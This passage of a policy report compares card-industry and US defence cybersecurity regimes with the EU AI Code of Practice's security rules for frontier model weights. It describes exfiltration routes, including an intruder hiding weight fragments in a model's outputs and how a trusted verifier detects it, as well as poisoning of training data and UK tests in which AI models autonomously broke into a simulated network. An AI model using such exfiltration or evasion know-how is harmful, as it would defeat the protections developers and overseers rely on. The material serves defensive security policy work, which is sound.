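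The customised approach takes much more work. According to the Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Roles and Responsibilities for the Customized Approach*, the company must document each control and explain how it meets the objective. It must also test the control, describe how it will keep the control working, and write a risk analysis showing that the control protects at least as well as the defined requirement would. Under Requirement 12.3.2, which the unofficial site WithPCI reproduces, senior management must approve this evidence, and the company must repeat the analysis at least once every 12 months.

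An outside assessor then devises tests for that control. According to the Council's *The New Approach to Reporting*, the assessor's job includes deciding what to review, what evidence to examine and what to observe. The assessor must not have helped to design or install the control, according to RSI Security's *How to Make Use of the PCI DSS 4.0 Customized Approach*.

The Merchant Risk Council's *What You Need to Know About the PCI DSS 4.0 Customized Approach* uses the requirement for strong, unique passwords as an example. Suppose the requirement's objective is to stop outsiders from taking over accounts by guessing login details. A hypothetical retailer, Willow, follows the defined route by setting its systems to reject weak passwords. The assessor inspects the settings and perhaps tries to create an account with a weak password.

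On the customised route, Willow abolishes passwords, and its employees log in with a smart card and a fingerprint. Willow has to show that this stops outsiders at least as well as strong passwords would. Its risk analysis has to cover problems that a password rule doesn't cover, such as lost cards, broken fingerprint readers and a help desk that might issue a new card to an impostor. Willow tests all this itself, and a senior manager signs the results. The assessor might then phone the help desk posing as an employee, and search for old accounts that still accept passwords. If the assessor gets in, Willow hasn't met the requirement.

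The Council also limits who can use this route and for which requirements. Companies that assess their own compliance can't use it, according to Schellman's *Preparing for the PCI DSS Customized Approach*. Some requirements allow no alternative. McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change* gives the example of the ban on storing sensitive authentication data, such as a card's security code, after a payment has gone through.

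Nobody seems to have published figures on how many companies use the customised approach, what it costs them or whether they suffer fewer thefts, so the evidence is mostly the opinion of people in the industry. GuidePoint Security's *PCI DSS 4.0* describes "significant additional work for both the entity and the assessor". In *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, the Council recommends the approach only for organisations with dedicated risk management staff, and warns that an assessor may be unable to validate a control if the paperwork is incomplete. An interviewee in American Banker's *PCI wants compliance to be customizable in 2021* worried earlier that customised controls could be "a slippery slope" for assessors who didn't know a company's network.

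PCI DSS is therefore a useful model of how to write an exception, but it provides little evidence that the exception improves security. The extra work probably discourages companies from customising a control merely to avoid a requirement.

### Defence contracts: fixed controls and self-declared compliance

Defence contractors hold a lot of controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings of weapons parts. Since 2017 they have had to protect it with the 110 controls in NIST SP 800-171, a list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company bidding for a contract attested that it complied or would comply, and a plan to implement the missing controls could be enough. The company needed permission from the Department of Defense (DoD) to deviate from the list.

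The government thus set the controls but left it to contractors to show that they met them. The DoD's inspector general, its internal watchdog, checked their compliance in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17, for example because a contract had expired or involved no CUI, and added one company from an earlier audit. One of these ten contractors used government equipment, so the findings about controls cover the other nine.

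All nine companies had weaknesses. At least seven did not consistently require multifactor authentication, such as a token as well as a password. Seven allowed weak passwords, six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities, and six failed to protect CUI on removable media such as USB drives. A system administrator at one company told the auditors that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses. Officials at another considered it unnecessary because their building had strong physical security. Under the PCI standard, the second company would have had to show that this physical security stopped attacks over the internet.

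The sample was small, and the auditors did not choose it in a way that supports estimates for all contractors. It is also easy to fail at least one of 110 requirements. A company with a 99 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, has only a 33 per cent chance of meeting them all. The kinds of weakness the auditors found are therefore better evidence than the number of companies with at least one. Most of these companies did not consistently require multifactor authentication, even though their contracts did and RAND lists it at SL1, its lowest level.

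Later audits found similar problems. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) reviewed five audits of 29 contractors, including one audit on the protection of AI data and technology. Four audits found poor authentication, and four found slow handling of vulnerabilities. All five found that DoD contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors complied with the requirements the auditors had selected. In 2019 the DoD did not know which contractors held CUI, so the officials could hardly have checked them all.

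The DoD partly addressed this in September 2020 by requiring its officials to verify compliance. But the inspector general pointed out in another report, *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*, that the new rule applied only to contracts awarded or extended after 30 November that year.

Contractors did risk punishment for false declarations. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim, and whistleblowers can sue on its behalf. In November 2026, two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle such allegations. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) calls this the largest cybersecurity settlement under the Act so far and says it followed a whistleblower's suit. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement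 With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that the companies claimed payment while knowing they fell short of the requirements, but did not allege any particular breach.

The government could bring this case because the contracts contained specific requirements. But the alleged false claims continued from January 2018 until October 2024, so the threat of punishment was a slow substitute for inspection.

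### CMMC: tiers and outside certification

The DoD's main response was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it announced in 2019 and simplified in 2024. The DoD mostly kept the existing controls and changed how contractors had to prove that they used them:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Planned proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic requirements | Self-assessment every year |
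| 2 | CUI | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | Self-assessment or, for many contracts, outside certification every three years; yearly affirmation |
| 3 | Information in high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers | Level 2 plus further controls | Assessment by the government |

In an outside Level 2 assessment, accredited assessors would read a company's records, interview its staff and test selected controls. Contractors began with self-assessments in November 2025, and many were to need outside certification from 10 November 2026, but the DoD suspended that second phase on 13 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*, DoD officials may not require outside certification during the suspension and must remove the requirement from tenders that already include it. The 110 requirements still apply, and the DoD CIO's *About CMMC* describes enforcement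 through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

The second phase was still on hold when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. A task force has considered giving assessors clearer guidance, recognising work done under other security frameworks and restarting the second phase with a narrower scope, but Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* notes that these are only options. Canada is going ahead with a similar three-level scheme. It will start adding outside certification to some defence contracts in spring 2027, according to MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026).

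### What certification costs

The DoD suspended certification mainly because of its effect on small companies, but estimates of the cost vary widely. According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by the research organisation CSIS, the DoD expected a first outside assessment at Level 2 to cost a small company about $102,000. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessors and the rest to preparation, documents and staff time. The DoD left out the cost of the security controls, reasoning that contractors should have had them since 2017.

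The US Small Business Administration estimated the total cost at about $593,800 for a small company that needs outside certification and $388,600 for one that can assess itself, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). If these figures describe similar companies, the suspension of outside assessment saves a small company only about a third of the cost. A company that had planned to ignore the controls would save more.

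Compliance is still a burden for small companies. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a company of five people, told Congress that the company had been quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per person, for preparing, paying an assessor and making any necessary fixes. A newcomer may also have to spend the money before it can compete for its first contract, while established contractors already have compliant networks.

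Small contractors have other complaints, and some have little to do with how strict the controls are:

- **Too few assessors.** By late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell to the government, argued that the shortage was driving up prices.
- **The wrong level.** Large contractors often require Level 2 of subcontractors whose work doesn't currently involve CUI, in case it does later.
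- **Careless marking.** When officials label too much information as CUI, companies have to secure whole systems for the sake of a few sensitive files.

The last two are failures of classification. CMMC sets tiered minimums based on the sensitivity of information, and minimums for AI models could similarly depend on the models' dangerous capabilities. Tiers are proportionate only if somebody puts each company in the right one, and it is harder to judge whether a model could help with a biological weapon than to judge how sensitive a technical drawing is. Lattie told Congress that the answer was "not to lower the bar" but to apply it to the information that matters.

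The DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had a different objection: she wanted a more dynamic programme, less focused on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). A three-year certificate is indeed weak evidence of security in its third year. But this is a reason to check more often, and the suspension leaves most contractors to check themselves. In two August surveys reported in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026), contractors' confidence about CMMC had risen, but their ability to back it up had lagged. The companies behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell compliance products and services, so they have an interest in that result.

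### How the Code differs

The three systems give companies different kinds of freedom:

| System | Who sets the objective | Who chooses the controls | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, defined approach | The Council | The Council | An outside assessor, or the company itself in some cases |
| PCI DSS, customised approach | The Council | The company | An outside assessor, with tests devised for the control |
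| Defence contracts before CMMC | The government | The government | The contractor, with occasional audits |
| CMMC Level 2, as planned | The government | The government | An accredited outside assessor for many contracts |
| Final Code | The company, above a minimum | The Code, with replacements allowed | The company, then the AI Office; outside review often optional |

The Code's rule on equivalent controls is close to the customised approach, but the Council requires more proof from a company that wants more freedom. Willow needs an outside assessor because it chose its own method, whereas a frontier developer that replaces a control must explain the change to the AI Office but may decide that it needs no outside review. Requiring outside review for replacements would have been a modest addition to the Code.

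Neither precedent lets a company define its own Security Goal. A shop can't decide to protect card numbers only from unskilled thieves, and a contractor can't decide that foreign spies are out of scope. The Code leaves signatories some choices of this kind, such as whether to expect attacks by states. Auditors could count the defence contractors' failures because every contractor had the same 110 requirements. If each had defined its own objective, the company that relied on locked doors could have argued that it had met its goal.

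The defence audits also suggest that a fixed minimum is not enough without outside checks. Contractors had to meet a minimum far more detailed than SL3, but while nobody checked, many fell short of even its most basic requirements. The drafters may therefore have weakened the code more in March 2025, when they stopped requiring frequent outside reviews, than in July, when they removed SL3. The second draft was the version most like CMMC because it had both fixed controls and accredited reviewers.

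The objection about cost applies less to frontier AI, because even the SBA's figure of $593,800 is under 1 per cent of RAND's figure for training GPT-4. But security against criminal gangs and insiders costs far more than the controls in NIST SP 800-171, and realistic break-in tests cost more than a CMMC assessment.

### Where the comparison fails

The threats to card companies and defence contractors are much better understood than the threats to AI companies. Criminals use stolen card numbers, so banks see the fraud and can often trace it to the shop that lost them. The Council can then learn which controls fail. A government that steals model weights might run them secretly for years, and there are few known thefts to learn from. A fixed list of controls for AI companies would therefore involve more guesswork, which is a reason to fix the objective and leave the method open, as the Council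 does.

Both fields also have many more companies than frontier AI does, and their systems are more alike. Assessors can apply what they learned at one small manufacturer to the next, whereas a frontier developer may run custom hardware that no outsider has seen before. That makes each inspection harder, but the Code's safety chapter covers only a small number of companies, which removes the biggest practical problem with CMMC. Europe would need a few very good teams of assessors rather than hundreds of ordinary ones.

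Frontier developers also have different incentives from defence contractors, who were guarding the government's information and might have lost little from a theft. Developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights, so they are less likely to neglect something as basic as multifactor authentication. The audits are better evidence of how developers would treat protections that mainly benefit others.

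The biggest difference is that the DoD and the card networks can refuse to deal with a company. A contractor without the required certificate doesn't get the contract, and the DoD doesn't have to prove in court that the contractor's security is inadequate. The AI Office isn't a customer and has to prove an infringement before it can impose a fine, so a vague goal helps a developer more than it would help a contractor.

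But a buyer has less power over suppliers it badly needs. In July 2026 the DoD wanted more suppliers quickly, and Davies called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with that aim in a memorandum (quoted in Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). Large contractors can still demand certification from their own suppliers. In a survey by the assessment firm Redspin, most respondents either had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it (MeriTalk, *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*), though they may be keener on certification than most contractors. The Code's drafters had less power than the DoD, because they needed companies to sign a voluntary text and had no contracts to withhold.

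## The SL5 Standard: writing a floor that can be tested and kept current

RAND's security levels are less exact than the 110 written requirements that American defence contractors had to meet. One objection to putting SL3 in the Code is therefore that it is too vague for an inspector to tell whether a company has reached it. Another is that requirements detailed enough to inspect would soon be out of date. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that tries to turn RAND's highest level into requirements, and it is useful evidence on both objections.

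### What the draft covers

The authors work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025. Its core team leads a group of about 100 technical contributors, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. The draft acknowledges OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

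The draft, dated March 2026, is version 0.1. It has no legal force, and its authors expect to change it significantly. It covers only measures that companies have to start years in advance, such as constructing secure buildings, influencing chip design and setting up staff vetting. Later versions will add the more ordinary controls.

The draft assumes a far stronger attacker than the one in the Code's glossary. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years and spending up to $1 billion. That is 100 times as many people as in the glossary and about 1,000 times as much money. The draft also protects more than the Code's specific controls do. It covers research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, the model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which a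 competitor could use to train a copy. It is mainly intended for a developer close to fully automating AI research.

### Filling in the blanks in NIST's catalogue

The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, the American government catalogue of controls that the Code's second draft also cited. Many of these controls contain blanks. One, for example, requires two people to authorise certain commands but lets each organisation decide which. Thiergart and colleagues keep NIST's wording, fill in some of the blanks and add guidance for AI. This format, called an overlay, lets a company that already uses the catalogue see at once what is new.

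The largest addition is the "Weight Enclave", a small isolated network inside a single building. It holds the weights and the machines that need direct access to them, and it runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Other research takes place on a larger network, which also has no connection to the outside world. The draft applies the catalogue to several threats that are specific to AI or especially serious for it:

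| Threat | NIST control | What the draft adds | Test | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An undetected intruder copies the weights out | Prevent exfiltration, SC-7(10) | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave | Attempts to get data out | The limit, and how often to test |
| An intruder who controls a computer reads the weights from its AI chip | Hardware-enforced separation, SC-49 | The chip controls access to its own memory | Checks on a sample of chips before the company accepts them, SR-5(2) | Whether suitable chips will be available in time |
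| A corrupt employee acts alone | Dual authorisation, AC-3(2) | One of the two people must hold the highest internal clearance | Not stated | Which commands need two people; whether a company can vet staff well enough |
| Outsiders plant harmful content in training data | Detection of unsanctioned information, AC-4(15) | Screening of all outside data that a model might read | Not settled | Whether reliable detection is possible |

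The row on AI chips links a threat to a test most clearly. An intruder with full control of the computer should still be unable to read the chip's memory, and the company can test this on real chips before paying for them.

### From a threat to a number

The limit on outgoing data shows how much work remains even when a control is well understood. An intruder who has taken over a machine in the enclave undetected still has to send the weights out through some connection, so the company installs hardware that limits the flow. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the company wants stealing them to take at least two years, it can let out at most about 2.7 gigabytes a day (2,000 gigabytes divided by 730 days).

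To test the limit, the company could give hired testers control of a machine inside the enclave and a dummy file the size of the weights. If the testers can move 10 gigabytes a day out of the enclave, a thief would need only 200 days to take the weights, and the control has failed. The company also has to add up what could leave by every route. If it keeps the same weights in four enclaves, each with a limit of 2.7 gigabytes a day, a thief who has broken into all four can take a quarter of the weights from each and finish in six months.

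This is much more definite than asking whether a company can "likely" stop an attacker, but the two-year target is invented for this example. Thiergart and colleagues say the limit should make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales" and list the specific thresholds among their open questions.

The limit also works only if the weights are much larger than the data the company needs to send out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies serving models to customers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. At 300 gigabytes a day, an attacker could copy out the 2-terabyte model in a week. A strict limit therefore suits a model used for internal research better than a popular chatbot.

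### Cost and feasibility

Thiergart and colleagues give no cost estimate, but some requirements are clearly expensive. The secure areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings with radio shielding, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Chip makers need years to add the required hardware features. At the time of the draft, some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on the computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers didn't claim that their chips could withstand physical attacks.

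The rules may also restrict how companies train models. Enclaves in different buildings can't be connected by a network, so large amounts of data would have to be moved between them on encrypted physical media. The SL5 Standard acknowledges that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. It also says it is unclear whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring it proposes.

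These are mostly problems with SL5 itself, which RAND considered impossible in 2024. They would matter much less for a minimum aimed at criminal gangs and insiders.

### Are RAND's levels too vague for a code?

The draft SL5 Standard weakens one objection to fixed minimums. RAND defined SL5 in one cautious sentence, and its experts disagreed widely about the level, but the draft turns it into requirements that a company could build to and often test. Some are very precise. For example, the metal racks around the most sensitive machines must reduce radio emissions by 100 decibels across a specified range of frequencies, and connections between buildings need two encryption devices from different suppliers.

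The draft SL5 Standard takes most of its precise requirements from existing government standards. For problems new to AI, it tends to leave the decision to the company. The company decides which models are capable enough to need SL5, how fast data may leave and how sensitive the detectors for poisoned data should be. Its own chief security officer or site security manager can certify its buildings, and the draft asks whether that provides meaningful assurance.

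If the AI Office adopted a text like this without filling in the blanks, companies would still define their own goals by choosing what goes in each blank. But the Office could fill in many of the blanks with a sentence each, for instance by requiring that theft through a model's outputs take at least a year. It might choose the wrong number, and experts would argue about it, but every company would have to meet the same number.

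### Writing out SL3

SL3 should be easier to write out than SL5. RAND's experts disagreed less about it, most of its measures already exist, and it doesn't require new kinds of buildings. The Code's second draft was a rough attempt at this, listing controls and referring to NIST's catalogue.

An SL3 version of the dual authorisation control could require two people to approve any command that reads or copies the weights, and any change to the software that enforces the approval. To test this, the company would give a tester one administrator's account and a fixed period, for example three months, to try to copy a dummy file. The AI Office could use the same test at every signatory, and it would settle most of the argument about whether a company had planned for a corrupt administrator.

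An SL3 standard would still face two difficulties. It would apply to models that serve millions of customers, so it couldn't rely on isolated networks or a tight limit on outgoing data. A company could also pass every individual test and still lose its weights through a route nobody had thought to test. The standard would therefore also need an overall break-in exercise in which testers choose their own route, though a single failed attempt would be only weak evidence that the weights were secure.

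### Would a detailed standard lock in old measures?

Some measures go out of date slowly. Thiergart and colleagues rely on a 1992 American memorandum for testing whether equipment leaks information through radio emissions, and on 2010 rules for secure buildings. The physical properties these documents deal with haven't changed much since. But their comments on Nvidia's chips could be out of date after one new hardware generation.

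Work by Rinberg and colleagues shows how a standard can hinder a better defence. They consider an intruder who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. A model picks each word partly at random, using randomness that a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. A separate, trusted machine that knows the seed can rerun the model and flag words that the model would have been very unlikely to choose. Small differences between machines make the check imperfect, but in tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, it limited the intruder to less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing data. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model that sends out about 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

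A company could achieve the same delay by limiting its outgoing data to 5 gigabytes a day. If a standard required that limit, a company with a busy public service couldn't comply, even if it had the newer defence and was equally secure against this attack. If the standard instead required that theft through outputs take at least 200 days, a company could use either method.

The risk of locking in old measures depends less on how detailed a standard is than on whether the details specify methods or results. The drafters of the Code moved towards results in March 2025, when they turned SL3 from a list of measures into a goal, but they didn't add a number that a company could test itself against. A standard can put the number in the requirement and the methods in an annex that its authors revise more often. This doesn't work for some protections, such as background checks, which have no obvious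 number to measure.

### When an AI model does the attacking

A standard that doesn't prescribe methods can still go out of date if attackers change. RAND and the Code describe attackers as groups of people with a certain amount of skill, time and money, and AI is changing what those people can do.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's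 median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automatic protection software, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in, though they still had no passwords.

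Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. They also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Frontier developers have such teams, so the test is weak evidence about whether an AI model could steal their weights. There is also some evidence that these models still can't carry out the most difficult attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of those rated Hard but none of those rated Elite.

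The test does show how cheap this kind of skill has become. At $168 per run, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. If each attempt against a much better defended company had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, and the attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because the same model tends to fail in the same way, and a good security team would notice the attacks long before all 6,000 had been made. But these problems, rather than money, would be what limits the attacker.

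Real attacks fit this picture. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* describes the NCSC's account of a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their AI tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper.

### What happens to the levels

The figures for the outside attacker in the Code's glossary (ten professionals, several months, up to €1 million) were roughly consistent with each other in July 2025. With AI, €1 million may now buy far more work than ten people can do in several months, so the definition can be read in two ways. If the AI Office treats it as a fixed amount of skill and effort, companies' goals stay the same, but criminals with that budget become stronger than the goals assume. If the Office treats €1 million as the measure, the attacker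 gets stronger whenever AI gets cheaper, and a company could meet its goal in 2025 and miss it in 2027 without having changed anything.

RAND's description of the attacker stays current longer than its list of SL3 measures. A company that promises to stop cybercrime syndicates has to stop them whatever tools they use, so the goal becomes harder to meet as the syndicates improve. The list doesn't adjust in this way, but someone could update it by repeating the expert scoring behind it. If AI now lets syndicates carry out some attacks that only state-backed groups could manage in 2024, RAND's method would move the matching defences from SL4 down to SL3.

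The order of the levels is less certain. RAND assumed that skill rises with resources, but an amateur with a powerful downloaded model might soon be more skilled than the professional hackers at SL2. The amateur would still lack a criminal syndicate's resources, such as money for bribes. AI may therefore blur the distinctions between the lower levels first, and affect insider threats less than attacks over a network.

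Some defences don't depend much on the attacker's skill. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows a model as much as it slows a person, provided that neither can alter the hardware. RAND lists such limits at SL4, but this is a reason to include them at a lower level where companies can use them without cutting off their customers.

### Goals that nobody revises

A list of SL3 measures fixed in December 2024 would now be two years old, and the AISI result suggests that parts of it would need replacing. Self-defined goals are better only if companies update them. Amazon's public framework predates the Code, and Help Net Security reports that the NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date.

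Under the Code's Measure 1.3, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a signatory must reassess its Framework before the usual 12 months are up if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate. Such grounds include security measures that have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. A signatory whose defences resemble AISI's network probably has those grounds now. This early reassessment is an advantage over a fixed list that nobody can change until the next review. But the company judges for itself whether it has grounds, and it can conclude from the reassessment that its old goal is still good enough.

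A code can have both a common minimum and this duty. A company would then have to raise its own goal when the threat grew, even if the drafters hadn't yet raised the minimum.

### Ways to keep a floor current

The Code's chairs proposed regular reviews, for example every two years, so that companies could plan ahead. They also wanted to allow emergency updates with immediate effect, but only in very rare cases. They had already attached recommendations on reviewing the Code to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which still included SL3, so they did not assume that the level would stay fixed.

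Two years is a long time between reviews for this subject. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. At one doubling every five months, the tasks would become about 28 times as long in two years. The ability to complete longer tasks doesn't translate directly into the ability to steal weights, but a reviewer setting the minimum for two years would have to guess what a very different attacker could do.

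The Code could instead refer to an outside standard that specialists could update every year. It partly allows for this already, because signatories recognise that they may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters. But if the Code referred to whatever version was current, a private body could change what counts as adequate security in Europe. The SL5 Task Force, for example, takes advice from the companies that its standard would cover, which helps to make the requirements practical but also gives those companies a say in how strict they are. If the Code instead referred to one dated version, that version could go out of date like any other list. The AI Office could reduce both problems by approving each new version before it applied and giving companies time to adapt.

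A code could also raise the minimum automatically when a model passes a capability threshold, as Google DeepMind does in its own framework. This ties protection to the harm a thief could do with the model, but not to the thief's ability to steal it. A company whose own model is poor at hacking still has to defend against gangs using a better one from another developer. The minimum would therefore also need to rise with the capabilities available to attackers, for instance when any openly downloadable model breaks into an agreed test network that has active defenders.

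Haigh, quoted by Help Net Security, expects open models to lag the frontier by four to six months. Companies would thus have some warning between the first frontier model to pass such a test and the first open one. That may be enough time to change software and approval rules, but not to replace chips or construct a building, so companies would have to start that work based on forecasts. Signatories must already estimate in their Frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and the AI Office could use these estimates to tell a company when to start preparing.

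The best arrangement is probably to name the attacker in the Code, put the tests and numbers in a standard that experts revise every year, and use capability triggers to force an earlier revision. The description of the attacker would rarely need to change, and companies would still know in advance which tests they had to pass. This would cost more to run than a review every two years, and the AI Office would need people who could judge each revision.

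The European Commission says that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined process for updating it. That suggests a first review by about mid-2027. Neither the Commission's explanation of the process nor the chairs' statement on publishing the Code includes a proposal to restore a security level. The NCSC estimates that models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's will probably be free to download in 2027.
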